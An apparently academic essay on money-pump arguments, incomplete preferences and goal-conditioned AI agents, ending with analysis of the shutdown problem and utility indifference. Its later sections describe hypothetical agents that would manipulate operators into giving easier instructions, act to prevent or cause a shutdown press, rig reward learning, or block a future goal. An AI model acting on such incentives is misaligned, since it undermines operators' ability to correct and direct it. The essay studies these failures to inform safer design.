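Gustafsson's pumps already allow for foresight by assuming that the agent reasons backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction. Critics object that some of the choices the agent must predict are at positions it could reach only by making a mistake, after which it would have less reason to trust its later choices. Gustafsson avoids this problem by ordering the offers so that the choice backward induction recommends comes first and ends the trading. The argument then requires only that the agent is rational, and trusts itself to be, at points it can reach without error.

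The pumps also need what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on earlier offers or spent coins. Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice denies this. A resolute agent keeps to a plan it has adopted, even where it would choose differently without the plan. It could hold crate P, plan to refuse every offer, and end up with P and all its coins.

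Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. An agent that follows a plan against its present preferences is irrational, because those preferences already cover everything it cares about. An agent that changes its preferences to fit the plan has given up its cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to achieve. If adopting a plan makes it impossible to depart from it, as when Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast, the agent has used an option that the original problem did not contain.

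A subtler version counts whether the agent followed its plan as part of the outcome, so that the agent prefers "P, as planned" to "R, against the plan". Gustafsson replies that a past decision is not in itself a reason to carry on, and that caring about it resembles caring about sunk costs. He relies on the rule that we should treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

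This rule is much more permissive about instructions than about plans. If the instruction is part of the outcome, as it was for Salant and Rubinstein's matchmaker, the warehouse agent never trades in a circle. It trades the red crate on a blue day for the blue crate on a blue day. The operator then changes the instruction, which isn't a trade.

Gustafsson's answer to one defense of agents who fall to money pumps also depends on the assumption that preferences stay fixed. In that defense, as Gustafsson reports it, the philosopher Brian Hedden compares an agent's successive stages to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players end up with a result that both rank below mutual cooperation. Gustafsson answers that the dilemma depends on the players having different preferences, whereas the stages of a money-pumped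 agent all share the same ones and should be able to coordinate. This answer works for the agent with three red crates, but it fails for the agent with ten instructions. That agent's red-day and blue-day stages have different preferences, so its choices can go badly overall without a fault at any stage.

Gustafsson also responds to Johanna Thoma, who distinguishes two standards of success: an agent should always aim for what it most prefers among the prospects still open to it, or it should pursue the ends fixed by its preferences over the prospects open at the beginning. Gustafsson sees no harm in holding an agent to both, because they never conflict for an agent that satisfies expected utility theory. That is true if the agent has one set of preferences, but an agent can satisfy the theory under each instruction and still face a conflict when the instruction changes.

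### A foreseen switch

The economics of changing tastes began with this conflict. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who plans how to spread consumption over time. On reconsidering later, the consumer will confirm the plan only if they discount future satisfaction at a constant rate. Otherwise, the division between 1957 and 1958 that looks best in 1956 will no longer look best in 1957. Someone who notices this can precommit, as Strotz did by taking his annual salary in twelve instalments instead of nine and forgoing the interest. They can also use "consistent planning", choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow.

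In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond illustrated the problem with an example about an addictive drug. Lotito uses it in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* to compare three kinds of agent. A person would most like to take the drug for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become an addict. But once they have started, addiction will make them prefer continuing to stopping. A short-sighted person starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A foresighted person sees that stopping is not a realistic option and never starts. A resolute person starts and then stops as planned, even though by then they would prefer to continue.

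The warehouse agent can face a decision with the same structure. In the morning its instruction is to end the day with a red crate, preferably an undamaged one. It knows that at noon the operator will tell it to end the day with a blue crate instead. It has enough battery for only one trip. A damaged red crate is nearby. An undamaged red crate and a blue crate are in a far aisle that the agent can reach only after noon.

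The short-sighted agent sets off for the undamaged red crate, receives the new instruction on the way, and comes back with the blue one. The foresighted agent knows it would do the same, and its morning goal ranks the blue crate last, so it takes the damaged red crate while it still can. The resolute agent fetches the undamaged red crate from the far aisle despite the new instruction.

In the drug example we side with the earlier self, and the short-sighted person does worst. In the warehouse, the later instruction usually has more authority, because the operator may have changed their mind for a good reason. Of the three agents, only the short-sighted one then delivers what the operator now wants. The resolute agent disobeys, and the agent with foresight delivers a damaged crate of the wrong colour. Another agent might go to the far aisle already intending to fetch the blue crate, because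 it wants to satisfy whichever instruction is in force when the day ends. It would behave like the short-sighted agent, but it would be applying a standard across instructions.

Foresight doesn't make the agent coherent overall either. If the blue crate is removed from the far aisle, the foresighted agent goes there for the undamaged red one. If the blue crate is put back, the agent takes the damaged red one nearby. Adding an option that it ranks last reverses its choice between the other two. Hammond proved a general result of this kind, summarised in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*. Under special assumptions, short-sighted and foresighted choice each correspond to a preference relation if and only if they coincide. Selden and Wei's *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives two sufficient conditions for the short-sighted and foresighted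 plans to coincide in a setting with a single commodity. One unchanging utility function can then represent the common plan, which reduces the risk of exploitation.

Whether foresight changes anything in the ten-day series depends on how far ahead the goals reach. If each goal covers only its own day, the agent still swaps every morning. If each goal concerns only the crate and the coins at the end of the ten days, the agent can reason backwards. The last instruction will be red, so it will finish with the red crate whatever it does before then. A swap to blue on the ninth day would cost one coin at once and another the next morning, with no effect on the final crate. The same reasoning applies to every earlier blue day. The agent keeps the red crate throughout and ends with 100 coins. It needs no aim of its own to escape this pump, only goals that all favour more coins. (In other cases,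 foresight could give an agent a reason to pay to prevent a switch.)

Another of Hammond's results on the Warwick page is that if a consumer predicts short-term fluctuations in their own tastes and prices stay constant, their total discounted purchases maximise a fixed long-period utility function. By analogy, an agent given predictably alternating red and blue instructions might appear, over a year, to have a steady taste for a certain mixture of crates. That would be weak evidence of an unconditional goal, because the utility function would depend on the schedule of instructions as well as on the agent.

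Strotz doubted that any neutral standard could settle conflicts between a person's earlier and later preferences, and wrote that the "individual over time is an infinity of individuals". In one of his examples, the oldest of several brothers divides the yearly income of an estate, and each year the oldest dies and the next takes over. Each brother can foresee that his successor will favour different people, so he may spend more on his own favourites while he can. Nothing in the brothers' preferences determines whose plan should prevail. In the warehouse, the latest instruction prevails because the operator gives it authority, not because coherence requires it.

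### Exploitation and expected utility

Money-pump arguments might still help predict what advanced AI will be like. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the argument that AI systems at least as capable as humans will behave as if they maximise expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit them. Bales thinks the argument fails at several points.

No one has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and still pay a penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. This may be unwise, but each payment reduces the agent's risk, so the agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss. Gustafsson calls the case for continuity only "almost" a money-pump argument. A designer could drop the axiom and still have a formal model of the agent, though a less informative one.

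Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid exploitation. An agent loses nothing to a money pump unless someone operates it, and that person must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to trade. Such a person could often use deception, better information or force instead, and the axioms protect against none of these. Making every preference consistent also takes effort that could go into other abilities, and maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable when the agent describes the world in fine detail.

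An AI that designs its successor may have a reason to pass on its cyclic preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor without the cycle might prefer A to C, and would then pay to trade C for A, even though its designer prefers C.

Human institutions support Bales's doubts. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles just as the agent's comparison of red crates did. A democracy is much like an agent with changing instructions, because its preferences change with its governing party. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the next Z to X. Yet boards and democracies survive despite competition, presumably because the losses are small or the benefits of these procedures outweigh them. A democracy accepts the losses from reversing old policies because its voters want to be able to change course.

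The best reply to Bales is to give up the claim that advanced AI will be fully immune to exploitation. Bales allows that pressure towards competence may still push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. Bales also notes that an exploiter isn't necessary, since ordinary events can lead an agent with inconsistent preferences through a losing series of choices. Gustafsson's "no rational luck" principle doesn't help here, because a prediction about real systems depends on which situations they are likely to face.

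This weaker claim is convincing for cycles within one instruction. An agent that keeps exchanging P, Q and R as crates come and go will run up costs on ordinary days, so its operator has good reason to correct it.

The reply also partly applies across instructions, because swap costs connect one day with the next. When the right crate is worth 1.5 coins a day, an agent that serves each day's goal perfectly still wastes the user's money, even without an adversary. An operator who looks at the total bill would want the agent to weigh success on a blue day against the cost of returning to red. This would put red days and blue days on a common scale of coins, as an instruction-inclusive utility function does, but it would not make the agent prefer either crate on days when nobody had asked for it.

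## Whether the agent must rank outcomes across different goals

If the warehouse agent never compares a successful red day with a successful blue day, it violates completeness, because it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. If this violation leads to losses, coherence would require the agent to have a common scale for all its goals.

Indifference is sensitive to small changes. An agent that is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one comes with an extra coin, but an agent with a preferential gap between them may still have no preference. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who cannot compare the different qualities of an apple and an orange. If small changes always removed gaps, an agent with gaps would be no more exploitable than an agent that was indifferent instead, and completeness would make no practical difference.

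An agent can have several goals and still rank every outcome. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between objectives. For example, a shopper who cares about both apples and oranges can still rank every combination of the two.

An agent that has only the separate functions U_red and U_blue, however, has no preference between any red outcome and any blue one. Incomplete preferences are usually described with a set of utility functions, an approach that Lederman discusses in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). On one common version, the agent prefers X to Y only if every function in the set gives X the higher expected value. The axioms leave each goal's zero point free, so this agent's set includes functions that put every red outcome above every blue one and others that do the opposite. As a result,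 no number of coins would make it prefer one job to the other.

### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Two customers have booked the agent for the same afternoon. One wants the red crate moved and the other the blue crate, but the agent's battery will last for only one job. The agent has accepted the red job and has 10 coins. Here "red (10)" means finishing the red job with 10 coins left. The agent prefers red (10) to red (9), but has no preference between blue (10) and either red outcome.

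A trader offers to swap the red job for the blue one at no charge. The agent does not prefer red (10) to blue (10), so its preferences allow it to accept. The trader then offers to swap back for one coin. The agent does not prefer blue (10) to red (9), so its preferences allow it to accept this too. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with red (9) when it could have kept red (10).

The weakness of this pump is that the agent's preferences permit each swap but never require it. The agent might keep the blue job, and then it has lost nothing by its own standards. Gustafsson therefore builds a pump that is meant to force the loss. The trader makes up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

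1. Pay one coin and keep the red job: red (9).
2. Pay two coins and keep the red job: red (8).
3. Swap to the blue job at no charge: blue (10).
4. Swap to the blue job for one coin: blue (9).

An agent that refuses all four keeps red (10). The argument relies on a principle of precaution, under which an agent should not pass up an option if doing so might leave it with a worse version of that option and cannot get it anything it prefers to the original.

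The agent reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where it might choose either blue (9) or red (10), since it prefers neither. Accepting the third offer gives blue (10), while refusing it risks the worse blue (9) and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to blue (10), so the agent would accept. The second offer is therefore a choice between red (8) and blue (10), and again the agent might choose either. Accepting the first offer gives red (9), while refusing it risks the worse red (8), and the agent doesn't prefer the other possible outcome, blue (10), to red (9). The agent therefore accepts the first offer and pays a coin to keep the job it already had.

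Gustafsson defends the principle with the simple pump. An agent that ends up with red (9) should regret the first swap, because that was when it gave up red (10). He adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does later. It follows that the first swap was irrational even for an agent that later keeps the blue job, and even if that agent was certain it would.

An agent certain to keep the blue job has no reason to pay a coin to protect itself from a mistake it knows it will not make. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

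### When the agent chooses between goals

Both money pumps require the agent itself to trade one goal for another. It ordinarily cannot do this, because only the operator can move it from "red task done" to "blue task done", and the agent makes no trade when the operator changes its instruction.

Gustafsson assumes that the pump is possible, and calls this a substantial assumption. He describes preferences between things that nobody could ever choose between as non-practical. If an agent has no influence over its instructions, a preference between success on a red day and success on a blue day seems to be non-practical. His remedy is to describe outcomes by the features that it is rational to care about. If what matters is that a customer gets the crate they asked for, the two bookings on one afternoon do offer a choice between "red, as requested" and "blue, as requested".

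Choices between outcomes that serve different goals are fairly common. Two users of a shared assistant may give it conflicting tasks, or an agent that finds its own work may have to decide which job to accept. An agent might also steer its user towards one request by the way it asks a question. A chain of command can settle a conflict between a developer and a user, but the agent needs another rule when the conflict is between two users of equal standing.

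An agent that must choose between two jobs with different goals can use a rule that doesn't rank their outcomes, such as taking whichever job came first or tossing a coin. Its choice therefore doesn't show that it prefers one job or is indifferent between them. To find out, we would have to raise the pay for one job slightly and see whether that decides its choice. An agent that takes the first booking whatever the second one pays has a procedure for choosing, but it still has a preferential gap, meaning that it neither prefers one job to the other nor is indifferent between them.

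The owner of an agent that doesn't rank outcomes across goals may well dislike this. If one job pays a hundred times as much as the other, the owner presumably wants the agent to take that into account. That gives the owner a reason to supply a common scale, but the money-pump argument was supposed to show that the agent needs one by its own standards.

### Thornley's rule

Thornley's objection to coherence arguments applies to more than the VNM theorem. Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem are also representation theorems, and neither is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem comes closest to supporting coherence arguments because it connects undominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson's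 money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so his case for all three depends largely on whether his pump for completeness works.

Thornley thinks the argument fails because an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow a simple rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the simple pump, an agent that has given up red (10) will not settle for red (9), so it keeps the blue job. In the four-offer version, an agent that has refused blue (10) will not take blue (9), so precaution is unnecessary. It can refuse the first two offers and finish with either red (10) or blue (10).

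Thornley shows that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent can have X now or go on to a later choice between Y and Z. It goes on only if at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X. If the rule then forbids Y because Y is worse than X, the agent must take Z. This goes against its preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then Z is also worse than X, and the agent would not have gone on.

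An agent could also lose by trading too little. Suppose it holds red (10) and could swap it for blue (10), then swap blue (10) for red (11). If it trades only for things it strictly prefers, it refuses the first swap and misses the extra coin. Thornley therefore proposes a broader rule, which he calls Caprice after Brian Weatherson's similar rule for agents with several probability functions. The agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good according to all of its utility functions and better according to at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. Here it rejects keeping red (10) and may end with either blue (10) or red (11).

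Gustafsson would reply that the rule, like resolute choice, violates Decision-Tree Separability by giving weight to an offer that is no longer available. This objection is strong against a resolute agent with cyclic preferences, which has to choose something it likes less. It is much weaker here because the agent that keeps the blue job takes an option its preferences allow anyway, and its history only breaks the tie. Even if separability is true and taking red (9) would be equally rational, an agent that always happens to keep the blue job does nothing irrational at that point. That is enough to block the pump when the aim is to predict how capable agents will behave.

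### What Petersen proves

Sami Petersen formalised this defence in 2023. In his version, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent chooses among plans that specify what to do at every point it might reach. A plan must pass two tests. First, the agent must not prefer another available plan to it, or be indifferent between it and a plan that is worse than another available plan. Second, the plan must not have been worse than one the agent could have followed earlier.

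Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. If the agent knows exactly what each choice leads to, it can meet this standard by looking ahead and picking an acceptable plan at each point. The same method works under uncertainty if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. If the agent instead reasons backwards from the end, the result holds without that restriction. All of these results allow gaps in the agent's preferences. The preferences also need not be fully transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" includes a strict preference.

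The proofs under uncertainty also assume that the agent's preferences between plans stay the same as it moves through the decision. A policy that ranks the red crate above the blue one until noon and below it afterwards violates this assumption. But we can include the instruction in the outcome, as before, so that all day the agent prefers "red, as requested" to "red, as requested, at a cost" and has no preference between either of these and "blue, as requested". Because these preferences are stable, the theorem then covers an agent that compares outcomes only within a goal.

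So an agent can avoid sure losses without complete preferences. Petersen does not show that agents will follow his rule, or that an agent with gaps in its preferences will serve its users as well as one that ranks all outcomes on a sensible common scale.

Petersen also asks what happens when the agent is offered options it had never considered. Suppose it gave up red (10) for the blue job, expecting no further offers, and a trader then offers red (9). It must refuse, or it will end up with red (9) when it could have kept red (10). It therefore reliably keeps blue (10) over red (9), although it has no preference between them. Petersen calls this effect, where the agent's past choices rule out an option that its preferences alone would allow, "trammelling".

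His result limits how far trammelling can go. It applies if the outcomes can be sorted into groups so that the agent can compare any two in the same group and no two in different groups. If its preferences are also transitive and chance plays no part, its choice always stays open among at least as many outcomes as there are groups. An agent that compares outcomes only under the same instruction has one group for each goal, so the best red outcome and the best blue outcome stay open however many surprises it meets. The limit would apply less neatly to a person's gaps, because people can often compare each of two careers with a third but not with each other.

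### Committing in advance

Wentworth once held that agents with incomplete preferences need not lose anything. In 2023 he and Lorell argued instead that such agents can do better by their own standards if they commit in advance to choices that complete their preferences.

In one example, two people share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the first ranks anchovy below both and the second ranks it above both. The first vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and the second vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. If each gives up that veto, they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. To make the deal fair, they let each veto lapse at random, with probabilities chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only net effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of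 mushroom.

The warehouse agent can make the same deal with itself. Suppose it receives one job every morning for 60 days. On 40 mornings the job is red and will leave it with 9 coins, and it may swap this for a blue job that leaves 10. On the other 20 mornings the job is blue and will leave it with 10 coins, and it may swap this for a red job that also leaves 10. An agent that trades only for what it strictly prefers refuses every swap. It could instead commit to accepting every swap from blue to red and tossing a fair coin to decide each swap from red to blue.

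| Policy | Red (9) | Blue (10) | Red (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every swap | 40 days | 20 days | 0 days |
| Commit in advance (average) | 20 days | 20 days | 20 days |

With the commitment, the agent does as many blue jobs as before and finishes 20 of its red jobs with one more coin each. The commitment is therefore better however the goals are put on a common scale.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that this kind of improvement is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of these and a third. They show that if no such trio exists, the options can be sorted into ranked groups and given utilities. They conclude that an agent without dominated strategies maximises a utility function. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and assume that the relevant trades have some chance of occurring.

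Thornley answers that the argument covers only an agent that refuses trades by default and does not look ahead. If the agent knows the 60-day schedule, the Caprice rule already excludes refusing every swap, so the agent gets the benefit without changing its preferences. If it has no idea that better trades are coming, it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley accepts that a designer who foresees the trades, but builds an agent that does not, might complete the agent's preferences. That is different from claiming that an advanced agent will complete its own.

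Wentworth replies that real agents plan ahead without knowing which trades they will be offered. Suppose the agent holds red (10) and can swap to the blue job, after which it has a 50% chance of being offered red (11). One participant in the debate argued that the agent must swap, because it gains a coin if the offer comes and otherwise has the blue job, which is no worse than red (10).

Thornley denies that the agent must prefer this gamble. The argument relies on the principle that one gamble is better than another if it gives a better result in some circumstances and never a worse one, counting gaps as "not worse". Francis and Gustafsson show that this principle leads to cycles. Take three equally likely circumstances and three gambles:

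| Gamble | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Red (11) | Blue (10) | Red (10) |
| G₂ | Red (10) | Red (11) | Blue (10) |
| G₃ | Blue (10) | Red (10) | Red (11) |

G₁ beats G₂ in the first case, G₂ beats G₃ in the second, and G₃ beats G₁ in the third. Each pair has a gap in the other two cases. An agent that followed the principle would prefer G₁ to G₂, G₂ to G₃, and G₃ to G₁, which is a cycle and therefore worse than a gap.

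Some gambles are still better than others. Francis and Gustafsson imagine someone with a gap between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet. One gamble makes them a lawyer if a coin lands heads and a poet if it lands tails. The other makes them a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, with an extra dollar either way. However the coin lands, they will not prefer the second gamble's outcome to the first's. Yet Francis and Gustafsson argue that rationality requires preferring the second gamble, because it offers the same chance of each career with more money, and the considerations that favour poetry balance out across the two gambles.

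This principle, stochastic dominance, shows where each side is right. The 60-day commitment keeps the chance of a blue job the same and improves the red jobs, so the agent should prefer it. The swap with a 50% chance of a further offer changes the chance of getting a blue job, so an agent with a gap between the jobs need not prefer it. Thornley makes a similar point about a designer who considers two situations equally likely, one in which choosing red forfeits a better red job and one in which choosing blue forfeits a better blue job. Committing the agent to either colour leaves it with the same 50% chance of missing a better job as before.

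Even when a commitment is worthwhile, the ranking it produces reveals little about the agent's goals. The agent committed to red (10) over blue (10) because of the trades it expected. If the colours in the schedule were reversed, the same reasoning would have it swap red (10) for blue (10) every time. These "completed preferences" therefore depend on which trades the agent expects. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the values involved may change as the agent learns which trades are available, and suggest that it would have to commit to a policy that allows for this.

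Risk does create a problem for agents that leave some outcomes unranked. Suppose both customers want as many crates as possible, and the agent can either move 8 of each colour or toss a coin and move 15 of one colour and none of the other. The even split is better for each customer on average, 8 crates against 7.5. An agent that values crates linearly under each goal would therefore prefer the split to the toss, even though it does not prefer the split to either result of the toss. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that if one gamble is preferred to another, at least one of its outcomes must be preferred to an outcome of the other. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that, over a rich enough set of outcomes, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both this principle and independence. Lederman would give up independence. Francis and Gustafsson would give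 up Negative Dominance, which seems the better choice here because the even split serves both customers better on average.

### Acting as if preferences were complete

A rule that refers to past choices might still fill the gaps in the agent's preferences. Each time the agent turns down an option, it rules out everything worse than that option, and from then on it behaves as if it had a preference. Several of Thornley's critics made this objection. He agreed that an agent could end up with complete preferences this way, but only after facing a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

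Petersen answers that a single run of choices reveals very little about preferences. Suppose the agent is offered red (11), red (10) and blue (10), and takes blue (10). An observer who assumes complete preferences must conclude that it likes blue (10) at least as much as red (11). If the next offer is red (11), blue (10) or blue (11), the observer will confidently predict blue (11), but the agent may well take red (11). An observer can always fit a complete ranking to an agent's past choices, but for this agent the ranking gives bad predictions.

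How long a goal-conditioned agent's refusals restrict its later choices depends on what it treats as a single decision. If it treats each afternoon as a separate decision, turning down red (10) on Monday does not stop it from taking red (9) on Tuesday, and the gaps in its ranking remain unchanged. If it treats its whole working life as one decision, its early choices restrict its later ones. Designers can influence this by deciding what the agent remembers and whether its goals extend beyond the current task.

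Wentworth's more practical worry comes from the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful agent that neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about. Thornley had proposed giving the agent a preferential gap between being shut down and continuing. Wentworth objects that an agent which picks a plan and sticks to it might pick one that involves blocking the button. This is a problem for the operator even if the agent found another plan equally acceptable. The same applies to instructions. We may want an agent to have no preference between red days and blue days so that it will not try to influence which it gets, but a gap permits the agent to leave the choice to the operator without requiring it to. Petersen agrees that his rule alone does not guarantee the right behaviour, and that Thornley's proposal needs its further conditions.

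### Whether gaps last

Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, since with different ones they would make choices they now dislike. Thornley points out that this reason disappears when the agent has a gap, meaning it lacks a preference between two options, such as red and blue. If it acquires a preference for red, it will choose red over blue, a choice it doesn't currently mind. Thornley reports Timothy L. Williamson's counterargument that filling one gap can lead to bad choices among other options, but was not convinced by a short version of it. So even if money pumps don't force an agent to complete its preferences, it might not resist if something else completed them.

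The way developers collect training data could be one such influence. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that raters comparing responses must always state a preference and cannot call two responses incomparable. These forced answers can make a fully rational person look less than rational. They could also teach a model a ranking that none of its raters had. The paper argues that we must abandon completeness if an AI system is to serve competing utilities.

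Developers can also deliberately train agents to have gaps in their preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button made the game last longer. The reward encouraged them to make every available length equally likely and to collect as many coins as possible given the length. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

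Length has the same role here as the instruction does for the warehouse agent. The trained agents pursue coins competently within each length and don't tend to favour one length over another. Grid worlds are very simple, and the reward was designed to produce this pattern, so we can't infer from this result what ordinary training would do. But these agents do perform well on each of several separate scales without learning to trade one off against another.

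## What happens when instructed goals are combined into one utility function

An operator who wants the warehouse agent to weigh red days against blue ones can supply the common scale that coherence leaves out. The simplest choice is a function that scores success at whatever goal the agent receives:

U(g, o) = 1 if outcome o achieves goal g, and 0 otherwise

This is an instruction-inclusive utility function, and an observer can use it to describe an agent that fetches whichever crate the operator requests. The description predicts nothing new, because such an agent never acts on a comparison between days when the red crate is requested and days when the blue one is. But if the agent chooses plans by their expected U, and some plans affect which instruction it will get, it has a reason to prefer one instruction to another, even though it wants neither crate for its own sake.

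### Easy goals and hard goals

Suppose the red crate is by the door, and the agent succeeds in fetching it with probability 0.9. The blue crate is on a high shelf, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.4. If the chance of a red instruction is p, the expected value of the day is

0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p

Changing an instruction that was sure to be blue into one that is sure to be red raises the agent's expected utility by 0.5, so the agent will give up any smaller amount of utility to do it. For example, it might spend part of the morning persuading the operator that the blue crate is damaged. An action that only raises the chance of a red instruction from 50% to 70% raises expected utility by 0.1.

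The operator can remove this incentive by adding 0.5 to the score of every outcome on a blue day, which makes both kinds of day worth 0.9. Coherence under each goal does not determine this constant, but it must exactly match the gap in expected score between the goals. If a better ladder raises the agent's success rate with the blue crate to 0.6, a blue day becomes worth 1.1, and the agent will accept a loss of up to 0.2 in score to get the blue instruction.

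Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove a similar result for an off switch. In their model, the agent acts, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. It maximises a normal utility function, U_N, if they have not pressed the button, and a function that rewards shutting down, U_S, if they have. If the reward for shutting down is low enough, the agent will take any given action that makes a press less likely, even if it gives up other utility to do so. If the reward is high enough, the agent will instead give up utility to make a press more likely. An agent that cannot reach the button might do harm so that its programmers press it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, consider this less serious than it sounds, since an AI that wants to shut down and can reach its own off-button will push it. An agent that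 wants an easier task usually has no such shortcut, because the instruction has to come from someone else.

An agent that cares about requests can still have these incentives. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that such an agent would be safe from them, as an objection to a theorem of Thornley's. The theorem says that an agent will reliably prevent a button press if it prefers what happens without one, and it assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button. The paper compares an agent that cares about requests with a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but would rather drop it than eat it once its owner says so. This describes behaviour after a request well, but in the paper's model the human speaks before the agent acts, so the agent has no chance to influence the request. An agent that plans with U also obeys every instruction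 it receives, and it still gains 0.5 by getting the easy one.

Planning with the combined function can even lead to a choice that is worse by every goal's standard. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, imagine a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The banking goal always yields 10 points and the medical goal always yields 1, but asking the mother subtracts a point under either goal. The child asks the mother, because that scores 9 points instead of 1. But asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the banking goal's standard, and 1 instead of 0 by the medical goal's.

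The child's preferences over goal-outcome pairs are coherent, and no other available plan ranks higher, so the child's plan is not dominated in the sense relevant to money-pump arguments. But someone judging the child by either goal would see only waste. A single utility function covering all instructions can therefore make an agent worse at achieving the goals it receives.

Armstrong and colleagues call a process for setting goals "riggable" if the agent's choices can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. An agent that maximises the combined value never makes a sacrifice like the child's if the process is not riggable, but if it is, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the agent sacrifice in that way. They trained simple agents on a grid-world version of the example. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Until it asked,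 it gave each goal half weight, so going straight for the banker's money had a nominal value of 4.9, though it scored −0.1 on the medical goal.

An agent that can't change the average can still influence when it gets each goal. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to want the other side to win instead. It is still equally likely to want white or black to win, but now it only has to lose, which is much easier. A warehouse agent might similarly leave the number of blue instructions unchanged but move them to days when the ladder is free.

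A stronger requirement is that the goal depend only on facts the agent can discover but not change. Armstrong and colleagues call a goal-learning process that meets this requirement "uninfluenceable". One example is an instruction to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. If the reward will instead be written an hour from now, the agent can write its own. Changing the instruction to refer to what people would have written had they never turned the agent on makes it uninfluenceable again. But operators usually want to change instructions in response to what the agent does, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

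### Compensating the agent for a change of goal

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed a technique called utility indifference, which is meant to let people keep a working switch between two goals. As Arbital's *Utility indifference* puts the aim, the AI should want to preserve the switch, and should want neither to prevent nor to cause its use. The technique replaces the fixed bonus with one that adjusts to the agent's prospects. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is its first action and

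f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Suppose the warehouse agent's standing instruction is to fetch the red crate, and the button switches it to blue. With success rates of 0.9 for red and 0.4 for blue, the bonus f added after a switch is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If the blue success rate rises to 0.6, f falls to 0.3, and the day is still worth 0.9 with or without a switch. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing the chance of a switch. After a switch, the bonus is constant, so the agent tries as hard as it can to fetch the blue crate.

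The same adjustment removes any reason to prepare for the switch. Suppose the agent can save a little time on the red job by blocking the aisle that leads to the blue crate. Its chance of success after a switch would fall to zero, but f would rise to 0.9 and fully compensate the agent, so the agent blocks the aisle. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up any utility under U_N, however little, to avoid a loss under U_S, however large. In their example, an agent that writes software for construction machinery would make no effort to ensure that the machines stop when someone presses the button.

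Soares and colleagues also object that the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which gives it a reason to "manage the news". Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the toss, the expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given no press would be 10, and the bonus would raise the expected value given a press to 10 as well. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem, but they consider the failure to preserve the switch harder to fix.

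Later work has made the conditions for success more precise. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that gives the agent the reward it would expect to receive once it has reached the button. This agent may still have a reason to choose a route that avoids the button. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference can ensure obedience under several assumptions, one of which is that the agent can still obey regardless of its earlier actions. The agent that blocks the aisle violates this assumption.

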